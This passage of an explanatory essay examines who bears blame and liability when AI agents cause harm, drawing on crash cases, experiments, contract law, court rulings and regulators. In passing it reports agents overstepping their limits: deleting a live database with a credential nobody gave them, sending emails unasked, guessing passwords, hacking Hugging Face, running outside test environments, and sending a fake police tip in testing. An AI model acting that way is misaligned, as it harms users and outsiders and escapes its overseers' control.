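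The verdict could still be overturned or reduced. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw it out, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

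*Benavides* shows that a manufacturer can't count on the driver to bear all the blame, though the jury still assigned McGee two-thirds of it. Such public findings are unusual because Tesla has tended to settle shortly before trial. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California, killing its driver. A settlement compensates the family without a jury deciding Tesla's share of the fault.

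Drivers can also blame the machine for their own mistakes. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Tesla and a driver whose Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

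### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers, each either a human or a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

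This fits the difference between the Therac-25, where the public blamed the computer, and Tempe, where Vasquez and the software both failed. It also suggests that approval prompts may unintentionally reduce the blame placed on an agent and its developer. If an agent deletes a file without asking, the error is the agent's alone, but if it asks and a tired user clicks "allow", both have made a mistake. However, the *Benavides* jury was not lenient with Tesla, and short hypothetical stories can't show how a jury would decide after hearing evidence for weeks.

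Operators may also blame themselves too much. In the drone study in *Don't blame me*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues, 274 people oversaw simulated delivery flights. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, and depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI had disabled none, two, four or five of them as unsafe.

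Participants with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The one-action group also made the best decisions, because the AI had left them only the correct action. Although they felt less responsible, they didn't hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did.

The last flight always ended in a crash, whatever the participant did. Right afterwards, the groups with at least two actions still rated themselves more responsible than the group with one. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided, but the result suggests that having options can make people feel responsible even when none of the options would help. An approval prompt usually offers two options, "allow" and "deny". If Ana feels guilty because she clicked one of them, she may never ask whether the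 maker should have shown her the arrival time.

The participants were novices and no real drone was at risk, so professional supervisors might react differently.

### Who pays, and how typical the cases are

A company can pay for an accident even when an individual takes the blame. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Tesla owes $243 million unless it wins its appeal. These payments don't contradict Elish's theory, which concerns blame, but the difference between blame and payment matters for AI agents because their terms of service are meant to shift the cost to the operator as well.

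| Case | Who could have prevented the harm | Who took the blame | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Vasquez and Uber | Vasquez, in the criminal courts | Uber, through a settlement |
| Key Largo | McGee and, according to the jury, Tesla | McGee two-thirds, Tesla one-third | Tesla, if the verdict survives |
| Ana's booking | Mainly the agent's maker | Ana | Ana, if the maker's terms hold up |

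Vasquez's employer shielded her from the family's claim for compensation. Ana has no employer to shield her, so she could be both blamed and made to pay.

The cases also can't show how common moral crumple zones are. Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate a pattern, and almost any accident looks like a failure of design if investigators study it long enough. But selecting famous cases might also make the problem look smaller than it is. Federal investigators uncovered Uber's failings because someone had died. Nobody will investigate why Ana's agent moved a meeting, so the obvious explanation, that she should have been more careful, will probably go unchallenged. To estimate this fairly, researchers would need to sample ordinary agent failures and compare what the operator could have prevented in each with how much blame they got.

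### Telling a crumple zone from ordinary fault

The operator of an agent is in a moral crumple zone only if they took more of the blame or loss than their power to prevent the harm would justify, while someone with more power took less. Showing that the agent was badly designed isn't enough. The operator's power includes what they could have done before the run, such as limiting the agent's access.

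One useful test would be to give other competent users the same task and screens, with enough time and a good reason to look carefully. If most of them also miss the problem, it's hard to call the original operator careless. They need the time and the reason because a mistake can be both common and careless. For example, only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Some of the others may not have understood the prompt, and some may not have read it.

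The developer's records matter too. If other customers had already reported the same failure and the developer hadn't fixed it or warned anyone, the developer knew something the operator didn't. But an operator who ignored a specific warning, turned off a safeguard or gave the agent access it clearly didn't need is at least partly at fault.

Ana passes this test because her product couldn't stop the agent from sending email and didn't show her the message. If it had offered a drafts-only setting and she had turned it off to save time, the lost morning would be largely her fault. Jer Crane of PocketOS passes only in part, because Railway had made it hard to see that his token could delete a database, but he could have kept a recent backup with another company. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on access settings rather than AI. This is the kind of explanation Elish describes, because it leaves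 the technology faultless. Whether it was unfair to the engineers depends on whether they could have known that the agent had such broad permissions.

### The employee and the firm

An employee assigned to supervise an agent usually has less power than the firm that chose to deploy it. Suppose a large flower retailer has its agent place 900 orders a day and tells an employee, Mia, to review them all in a 7.5-hour shift, which gives her 30 seconds for each. Checking an order against the stock and the shop's opening hours takes two minutes, so she can properly check 225 orders, or 25%.

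One day she misses an order for $40,000 of flowers that will arrive while the shop is shut. Two minutes' work would have caught it, but she didn't have two minutes for every order, and nothing marked this one as different. If the retailer fires her and keeps the quota, she is a moral crumple zone. If she had spent the shift watching television, she would share the fault, as Vasquez did, but the retailer would still be responsible for a quota that even a diligent reviewer couldn't meet.

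The retailer decides how many orders Mia reviews, how much the agent can spend, and whether to use an agent at all. Htin would therefore give firms that deploy AI their own duty to design a workable role for the human, and would distinguish real oversight from "warm body" roles, in which a person is present but has no influence. Passi and Singh similarly want firms to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it. A firm that does neither can't fairly present its employee as the safeguard.

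Choosing to deploy an agent doesn't make a firm responsible for everything that goes wrong. The retailer can change Mia's quota but not the model, and it may know nothing about a defect that the developer has seen in hundreds of other shops. The retailer can treat Mia unfairly and still be treated unfairly by the developer. Ana both chose to deploy her agent and has to supervise it. It is fair to hold her responsible for connecting her email account, but she lacks the bargaining power that a large retailer might have to get a drafts-only setting added.

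## Do responsibility disclaimers hold up in law?

A contract can divide a loss between the people who agreed to it, but it can't take away anyone else's right to sue. Ana's client never accepted the booking agent's terms, so those terms don't stop the client from suing Ana, the agent's maker or the company that trained the model. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says that contracts between businesses and AI vendors do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may scrutinize a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

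A disclaimer therefore matters most when an operator sues a developer, because both agreed to it. When an outsider sues, the disclaimer mainly affects who reimburses whom afterwards. None of the AI rulings described below decides whether a clause like OpenAI's, which makes users responsible for what their dots do, binds a customer who accepted it. The general law on standard terms is the best guide to that question.

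### When an operator sues the developer

Developers have the most freedom in the United States. Courts there generally enforce standard terms unless the terms are unconscionable, meaning roughly that they are grossly one-sided and the customer had no real choice. Many states also won't enforce terms that excuse deliberate wrongdoing. California's Civil Code, for example, voids terms that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule to a term that only limited damages in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). The rule is unlikely to help Tom, the florist whose agent ordered $40,000 of flowers, because an ordinary defect in a developer's product isn't a willful injury.

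European consumers have more protection. Suppose Ana's brother Jonas pays for an agent that he uses only at home. When he asks it to remove duplicate photos, it deletes twelve years of family pictures, and a data-recovery firm charges him €900 to restore them. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer like Jonas if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU Court of Justice told national courts to consider whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

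Jonas might have agreed to take responsibility for choosing the wrong folder, but he is unlikely to have agreed to pay for deletions the agent never showed him. A court applying *Aziz* could therefore consider how much of what the agent was doing he could see and stop, although the directive's drafters did not have AI agents in mind.

An "as is" clause is also weak against an EU consumer. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a paid service must meet the standard that consumers can reasonably expect. A company can offer less only if it tells the customer specifically what is missing and the customer separately and expressly accepts that, so a sentence in capital letters on page nine of the terms isn't enough. The directive lets customers have the service fixed, get a price reduction or end the contract, but it leaves compensation for other losses to national law, so Jonas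 may find it easier to recover his subscription fee than his €900.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a very similar fairness test. It also gives consumers a right to repair or compensation when digital content causes damage to their other files that the seller would have prevented with reasonable care. Lawyers may disagree about whether an agent counts as digital content or as a service, and the rules for each differ. These protections are probably one reason OpenAI has separate consumer terms for Europe and the UK.

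Ana is worse off than her brother. She opened her account mainly for her firm, so EU consumer law probably doesn't cover her, even when the agent books her holiday. If German law governs the contract, it would still give her some help. German courts can refuse to enforce a standard term that puts a business at an unreasonable disadvantage, and they are generally reluctant to let companies exclude liability for gross negligence.

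A British florist in Tom's position could rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Under the act, a company that uses its standard terms to limit liability for negligence or breach of contract has to prove that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the limit is a fixed sum, the court considers the company's resources and whether it could have insured itself. A leading AI developer's resources would count against it. It would have a better argument on insurance, because it can't predict what customers will connect. But businesses often choose a foreign law for their contracts with each other, and the British and German rules may then not apply.

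Even if Tom defeated a cap, he would still have to show that the developer broke a promise or was careless. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to protect themselves by making human oversight a condition of the contract. A business that skipped the required reviews would then itself have broken the contract, even if the reviews would not have caught the error.

### When an outsider sues the operator

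Tom's wholesaler wants $40,000 for the flowers and has a strong claim. The District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Tom can't escape the order just because he never saw it.

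The act's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, and held whoever used it responsible for the results. One of their examples in 1999 was a computer that orders goods when stock runs low, which is what Tom's agent does. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously rather than just automatically, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to fit. A court could use that comment to give Tom some relief, but it is not one of the act's rules.

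Section 10 covers mistakes, mostly those made by people other than the operator. Suppose a customer orders from Tom's sales agent and types 1,000 roses instead of 10. She can undo the order if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she reports it promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the roses and hasn't benefited from them. Tom's terms can't remove this right, but a confirmation screen can, because it gives her a chance to correct the error. The rule depends on whether she had that chance, not on how often people click through such screens without reading them.

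Tom can't use the same right against his wholesaler, because his own software made the mistake. He has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, and his chances are better if the wholesaler had reason to know something was wrong.

A newer model law on automated contracting directly addresses unexpected behavior by software. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published it for countries to adopt in whole or in part. The model law attributes an automated system's action by the procedure the parties have agreed or, if they have agreed none, to the person who used the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution doesn't require the user to know about each step the system takes, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent it.

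Under an optional article, however, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose Tom lives somewhere that has adopted the article and usually orders $800 of flowers a week. An order for $40,000 is 50 times his usual amount, and a wholesaler who has supplied him for years ought to suspect an error. If his agent had ordered $1,200 of tulips, Tom would probably have to pay, because nothing about that order would look odd to the wholesaler.

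The optional article depends partly on what the user could have known, so it comes closer than most rules to matching responsibility with oversight. UNCITRAL's guide notes that a user might not readily understand information about how a system works, so that information may not settle what the user should have expected. But the article applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a wholesaler's standard terms could exclude it. The model law also doesn't affect any claim Tom has against the agent's developer, so that claim still depends on the terms he accepted.

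Outsiders have also sued over what a company's software told them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a grieving customer brought a claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia after the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant ones, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

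Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A chatbot on a cosmetic medicine practice's website had falsely told visitors that the practice's two directors were specialists in plastic surgery. The practice argued that an outside company had built the chatbot, that its training material contained only accurate information about the directors, and that the chatbot worked autonomously. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) summarizes the ruling as rejecting the defense that the chatbot is a third party.

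The Hamm court reasoned that the chatbot was a technical tool and that the practice had sufficient control over it. After a consumer association complained, the practice had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", which the court took as evidence of that control. This is good evidence that the practice could correct the chatbot, but weak evidence that it knew enough to do so sooner, because preventing an error requires anticipating it. The court ordered the practice to stop making the claims and pay €260 towards the association's costs, so the ruling doesn't settle who would owe damages for a larger loss. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

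Ana's client could make a related argument about the email. Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to borrow from agency law, under which a person may be bound by the acts of someone who reasonably appears to have authority to act for them. The email came from Ana's account and concerned Ana's meeting, so the client had good reason to think she had authorized it. Ana may also be bound to the ticket purchase under agency law. Someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act can ratify it, so if Ana takes the flight that lands at ten, she will find it hard to argue later that she never agreed to buy the ticket.

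Other harms fit neither contract law nor the rulings on false statements. If Ana's agent deletes a client's files, the client would normally have to show that she was careless. Frankfurt Kurnit lists several things a court might examine, including how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent and monitored it. Being unable to see what the agent was doing could help Ana, because she wasn't careless if no competent user would have noticed the problem. It could also hurt her, because a court might find it careless to give such an agent access to clients' files. Contract terms that require oversight could add to the case against her, as evidence that she knew the agent needed it.

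California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's argument for both operators and developers, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to somebody else. An operator can therefore still try to show that the developer had more power to prevent the harm.

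### When an outsider sues the developer

An outsider may prefer to sue the developer, which usually has more money than the operator and more control over the agent's design. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, considered such a claim in a ruling dated 28 May. Two publishers had sued Google over the AI summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and dubious bills. It had mixed up the publishers with other companies, a connection that none of the pages it linked to made.

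Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court decided that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they reorganized the sources and added claims found in none of them. It attributed the results to Google because the company had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

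The court accepted that users might be able to check a summary, but held that this doesn't normally excuse whoever made the statement. It compared the summary to a front-page headline, which can be defamatory even if the article inside corrects it. Nothing in the summary indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

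The Munich ruling is an interim injunction, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. The publishers also had an easier claim to prove, because a German court can order a party to stop interfering with someone's rights without finding it at fault. Damages would usually require fault, so the ruling establishes whose statement it was more clearly than who would have to pay for lost sales.

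The new EU Product Liability Directive should make some compensation claims easier. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes harm, even if it took all reasonable care. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable too, and this may include the developer of the underlying model. Any individual who suffers a covered loss can claim, whether or not they bought the product, but companies can't.

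The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes purely financial loss, property used exclusively for work, and data used even partly for work.

| What a defective agent does | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes Jonas's family photos, which he has no free way to restore | €900 for data recovery | Yes |
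| Turns off the heating in a private flat in winter, and a pipe bursts | Water damage to that flat and the one below | Yes |
| Deletes a company's booking records | Lost business and the cost of rebuilding the records | No, because the victim is a company and the data is for work |
| Moves Ana's meeting | The client's fee for an idle photographer | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Orders flowers for a week when the shop is shut | The price of the flowers | No, because the loss is purely financial |

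Companies can't use a contract to limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. If Jonas can prove that his agent was defective, a clause making him responsible for its actions doesn't defeat his claim. Courts can help people who can't see inside the product by ordering the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and by presuming a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

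Failing to supervise an agent can weaken an operator's own claim against the manufacturer, but not an injured outsider's. If Jonas carelessly approved the deletion, a court may reduce his compensation or refuse it. In the burst-pipe example, the neighbor downstairs had no control over the agent, so the manufacturer can't reduce her compensation by showing that its customer failed to supervise the agent.

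The directive doesn't change who bears most of the losses described here, because agents that send emails, buy things and edit company records usually cause financial harm. It also protects the injured person rather than the operator. A developer that has compensated that person may still be able to recover the money from a business customer under an indemnity, if national law allows it.

In the United States, people outside the contract have tried other ways to hold developers liable. Frankfurt Kurnit describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims against a company whose AI tools screen job applicants for employers. The applicants didn't have to show that Workday was their employer, because the court accepted the theory that it could be liable as the employers' agent. The decision doesn't establish that Workday discriminated, but it suggests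 that a clause denying an agency relationship may not protect a developer much against people who never signed the contract, if the developer's product does the employer's work.

Frankfurt Kurnit also expects claims that an agent was defectively designed because it lacked guardrails or did not ask for approval before high-stakes actions. A court would probably consider whether a safer design was feasible. Ana's client could point to the missing drafts-only setting, which would have been inexpensive to add.

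### How far rulings on statements apply to actions

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that the Munich and Hamm decisions and earlier rulings in Frankfurt and Hamburg are converging on the principle that a company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is responsible for what the system tells people. Schneier goes further and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is responsible for what its human writers produce and for the contracts its staff sign, so excusing it when it uses software instead would reward it for replacing those people.

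The reasoning about attribution applies easily to actions. If a company can't disown its chatbot's promise of a discount, it probably can't disown a refund its agent pays out. Sending an email is both an action and a statement, so Ana's message to her client is close to the cases courts have already decided. Rejecting the "users can check" defense makes even more sense when an action harms an outsider. A reader can at least open the links under a summary, but PocketOS's customers had no way to check a deletion before it happened.

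The rulings help operators much less in their own disputes with developers. The Munich court stressed that the summary carried no warning, but agent terms contain many warnings, and the operator has accepted them, whereas the publishers had not agreed to any terms. An operator could argue, as the court did, that constant checking would defeat the purpose of the product, which applies at least as well to an agent as to a search summary. But a developer would answer that the operator bought the product knowing that it required supervision.

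It is also harder to decide whether an agent's action was wrongful. A false accusation of fraud is usually wrongful whatever produced it, but buying flowers, deleting a file or moving a meeting is wrongful only in some circumstances. A court therefore has to consider who authorized the action, whether anyone was careless, and whether the law compensates that kind of loss.

The companies held responsible in these cases also had different roles. Google was the developer, operator and platform, so the Munich court didn't have to choose between them. Air Canada and the medical practice had put chatbots on their own websites, and the Hamm court held the practice responsible even though another company had built its chatbot. If courts follow Hamm, Ana will probably be responsible for her agent's email because she put it to work in her name. If they emphasize the Munich court's point about who controls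 the algorithms, the agent's maker and the model's developer face a greater risk of liability. A court could also adopt both views and let the client sue any of the three.

### When nobody may be liable

An outsider's right to sue is of little use if no person or company meets the conditions for liability, such as intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

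Suppose Tom asks his agent to find the cheapest roses in the city, and it guesses the password to a wholesaler's private price list. A human assistant who did this would probably be committing a crime. But neither Tom nor the developer intended it, and the agent can't be prosecuted because it isn't a legal person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes cases like this, where an agent goes beyond a user's lawful instructions, as one source of a responsibility gap in criminal law. The paper adds that an agent might hire gig workers to carry out parts of a crime, and that they might not know what they were helping with.

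The wholesaler could also bring a civil claim under the hacking law, but would have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorized access. AB 316 stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, but the wholesaler would still have to prove intent as part of its claim.

Intent is much easier to show when an agent does what its developer built it to do. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity's Comet, which logged into people's Amazon accounts to shop for them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge found that Amazon would probably succeed because Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in June. If the reasoning survives, an operator's permission won't be enough to make an agent's access lawful, even if the developer's terms clearly leave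 access decisions to the operator.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. His warning, which Stanciuc relays from Bloomberg, is most convincing for criminal law and for civil claims that require intent. Negligence requires only carelessness, so the wholesaler could still sue Tom for giving the agent too much freedom, or the developer for releasing an agent that guesses passwords. The claim would fail if both had taken reasonable care, or if the law didn't compensate that kind of loss. The wholesaler would then bear the loss, and the disclaimer between Tom and the developer would make no difference. Members of Congress have proposed bills to hold developers liable in some of these cases.

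Krook attributes the gap largely to the fact that neither the user nor the developer can predict exactly what an agent will do. But negligence usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. As incidents accumulate, foreseeability becomes easier to prove. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database with a token it found in an unrelated file, developers have less excuse for being surprised when an agent uses a credential that nobody gave it.

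## What have regulators said about responsibility for an agent's actions?

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. A consumer authority can fine a business for what its agent told customers, and a law can require a developer to build a stop control before anyone gets hurt. Either way, someone must decide who is responsible, and regulators don't always consider whether that party could have supervised the agent.

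Regulators' statements also differ in legal force. A binding rule creates duties that a court or an authority can enforce. Guidance sets out how an authority interprets existing rules. A speech creates no duties, though it may show which companies an authority will investigate next.

### The UK's employee comparison

On 9 March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does" (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

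The guidance isn't law, but the consumer law it explains is binding. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the CMA can use its new direct enforcement powers against an agent's conduct as it can against a person's. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may have to compensate customers.

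Under the employee comparison, the business is responsible to the customer and the authority, but the comparison doesn't determine what the business can recover from its supplier. Suppose a British online florist has a turnover of £2 million and pays £1,000 a month for an agent that handles refunds. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater, so the florist could be fined up to £300,000. If the supplier's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, the florist could recover at most £12,000, and a court might not let it recover any of the fine.

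The CMA also expects a business to train and test the agent before using it, or check that the supplier has done so. The business should tell customers they are dealing with an AI if that might affect their decisions. Once the agent is in use, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review what it does, and the business should fix problems quickly, for example by changing the agent's prompts. In one of the CMA's examples, a refund agent keeps overlooking a shop's extended returns policy, and the shop has to notice and correct this.

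Regular review is more realistic than approving every action, because a reviewer has many chances to find a recurring error. Suppose the florist's agent decides 400 refund requests a week and wrongly refuses eight of them, or 2%. An employee who reads 20 randomly chosen decisions each week has about a one-in-three chance of seeing a wrong refusal in any one week, and about an 80% chance of seeing at least one within four weeks. By then, however, the agent has wrongly refused refunds to 32 customers, and the florist is responsible to all of them.

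The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are ultimately responsible if an AI agent does something illegal, and it doesn't accept the supplier's greater control as an excuse. It seems to assume that a business can supervise an agent well enough if it tries. This is reasonable for faults that the business can fix by changing the prompt or sending some requests to a person. It is less reasonable for faults in the underlying model, which a business such as a florist can't retrain. If the florist's agent makes the same error with refunds after every change of prompt, the only effective control left is to stop using it for refunds.

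This guidance would not help Ana's client much, even in Britain, because it covers how businesses treat consumers, and the client was hiring a photographer for work.

### When the agent belongs to a consumer

The CMA's companion paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published on the same day, covers agents that consumers use for themselves and identifies over-reliance as one of the main risks. People who delegate for a long time may defer too readily to the agent and become less able to notice errors or step in, unless the product has clear limits, prompts and ways to override it. The CMA treats this complacency as a reason to design products better rather than a failing of the user.

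The paper describes an imaginary service that manages a customer's shopping, subscriptions and household bills. Its agent might switch the customer to an unsuitable energy tariff, search only part of the market without telling them, or favor companies that pay commission. The CMA suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, thorough logs, human oversight by the business that runs the service, and "clear accountability including liability if agent acts outside customer instructions".

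That last phrase doesn't specify who should be liable. The CMA lists it among safeguards for a business to adopt, so it most likely means the business should accept liability when its agent exceeds the customer's instructions. OpenAI's clause does the opposite by making users responsible for their dots. But the CMA calls its safeguards illustrative, and a company doesn't break the law just by omitting one.

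The CMA expects a shop's employees to catch an agent's mistakes through regular review, but warns that consumers using agents at home may lose the ability to do so. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent too, so psychology alone can't explain the difference. It makes more sense as a judgment about resources, because a business can hire a second reviewer, reduce the workload or negotiate with its supplier, whereas a consumer usually accepts the product as it comes.

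The CMA isn't seeking new powers over agents. In its paper, it asks whether existing protections are adequate, but concludes that they already provide "a strong foundation" and that sweeping regulation could hold back innovation.

### US officials and the companies that build agents

In the United States, officials have said more about developers. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He said that companies had announced that their agents had escaped control, but that the audit trails then showed people had told the agents what to do. He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the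 consequences.

The comparison works well when someone tells an agent to do something harmful. Ferguson was responding to a summer of security incidents, above all one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. In *A view from DC*, an opinion column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan describes those agents as hacking bots that OpenAI had failed to isolate properly. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents, so there was no separate customer to blame.

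A hammer is a poor comparison for an agent that chooses its own steps. Nobody told the agent at PocketOS, the car-rental software company, to delete the live database, and Ana never told her agent to write to her client. It is also unclear which company is comparable to the person holding the hammer when one trains the model, another builds the product and a third uses it.

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, tries to adapt Ferguson's position to such cases by separating what each party contributes. In Brinsa's example, an employee asks an agent to handle a customer complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software company has configured it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then discloses private information, the employee's request explains very little of what happened.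 An investigator would have to establish who created each condition, who knew about the risk and who could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Ferguson's record suggests he wouldn't hold a developer responsible for everything its product does. In September 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a company shouldn't be liable merely because others could use its general-purpose tool to deceive people. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. His argument applies less well to the maker of an agent, because an agent can carry out the harmful act itself, whereas a person still had to post the reviews that Rytr wrote.

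He also supported a case against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its AI could do. The FTC could similarly test a developer's claim that customers are always in control. If the product hid important actions from users or ignored their instructions to stop, the claim might be deceptive even if the terms made the user responsible.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, and the test for unfairness does depend on what people could have done. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Customers who can't see an agent's emails before it sends them have no reasonable way to avoid the harm those emails cause. The FTC would have a weaker case if the maker offered a clearly labeled drafts-only setting. A contract term that assigns responsibility to the customer doesn't settle whether the harm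 was avoidable, because it doesn't give the customer a way to avoid it.

Five days after Ferguson spoke, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the agency planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, including METR, a research group that both companies had used to investigate incidents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and agents that operated outside their test environments. An inquiry can produce records that no customer could get, though it isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

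Ferguson strongly emphasizes such records. Zweifel-Keegan thinks his insistence on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard", under which companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. That is probably too strong a conclusion from one public appearance. Brinsa points out that the remarks aren't backed by any rule, statute or court decision. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the FTC shouldn't be an overarching regulator of AI.

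If logs become the main evidence, operators may be at a disadvantage, because many agents don't give them detailed records. A log can also show that Ana asked for a trip to Lisbon and clicked "allow", but not that the screen left out the arrival time. Someone reading it quickly would think she had simply told a tool what to do.

The White House took up the issue a few days later. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that Ferguson and the director of national intelligence would head a new Super Intelligence Force. Stanciuc reported that the following Friday, the task force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Unless a tester asked for the fake tip,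 this case is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's view that agents only do what people tell them, but Anthropic was again both developer and operator.

So far, no rule enforces the task force's warning. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that, by the White House's account, members didn't discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting on 15 October. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". One of its leaders is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and other problems. The task force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle its approach.

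The administration relies on existing law, which leaves open the hardest case, when one company builds a model and another uses it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Stanciuc notes, however, that it remains unclear which of the two companies is to blame. Officials have so far spoken most clearly about incidents in which one company both built and used the model.

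### What the EU's AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act gives the developer and the business operator separate oversight duties, so each is responsible for the part it controls. The main duties, in Articles 14 and 26, cover only high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications, assesses creditworthiness or helps run critical infrastructure.

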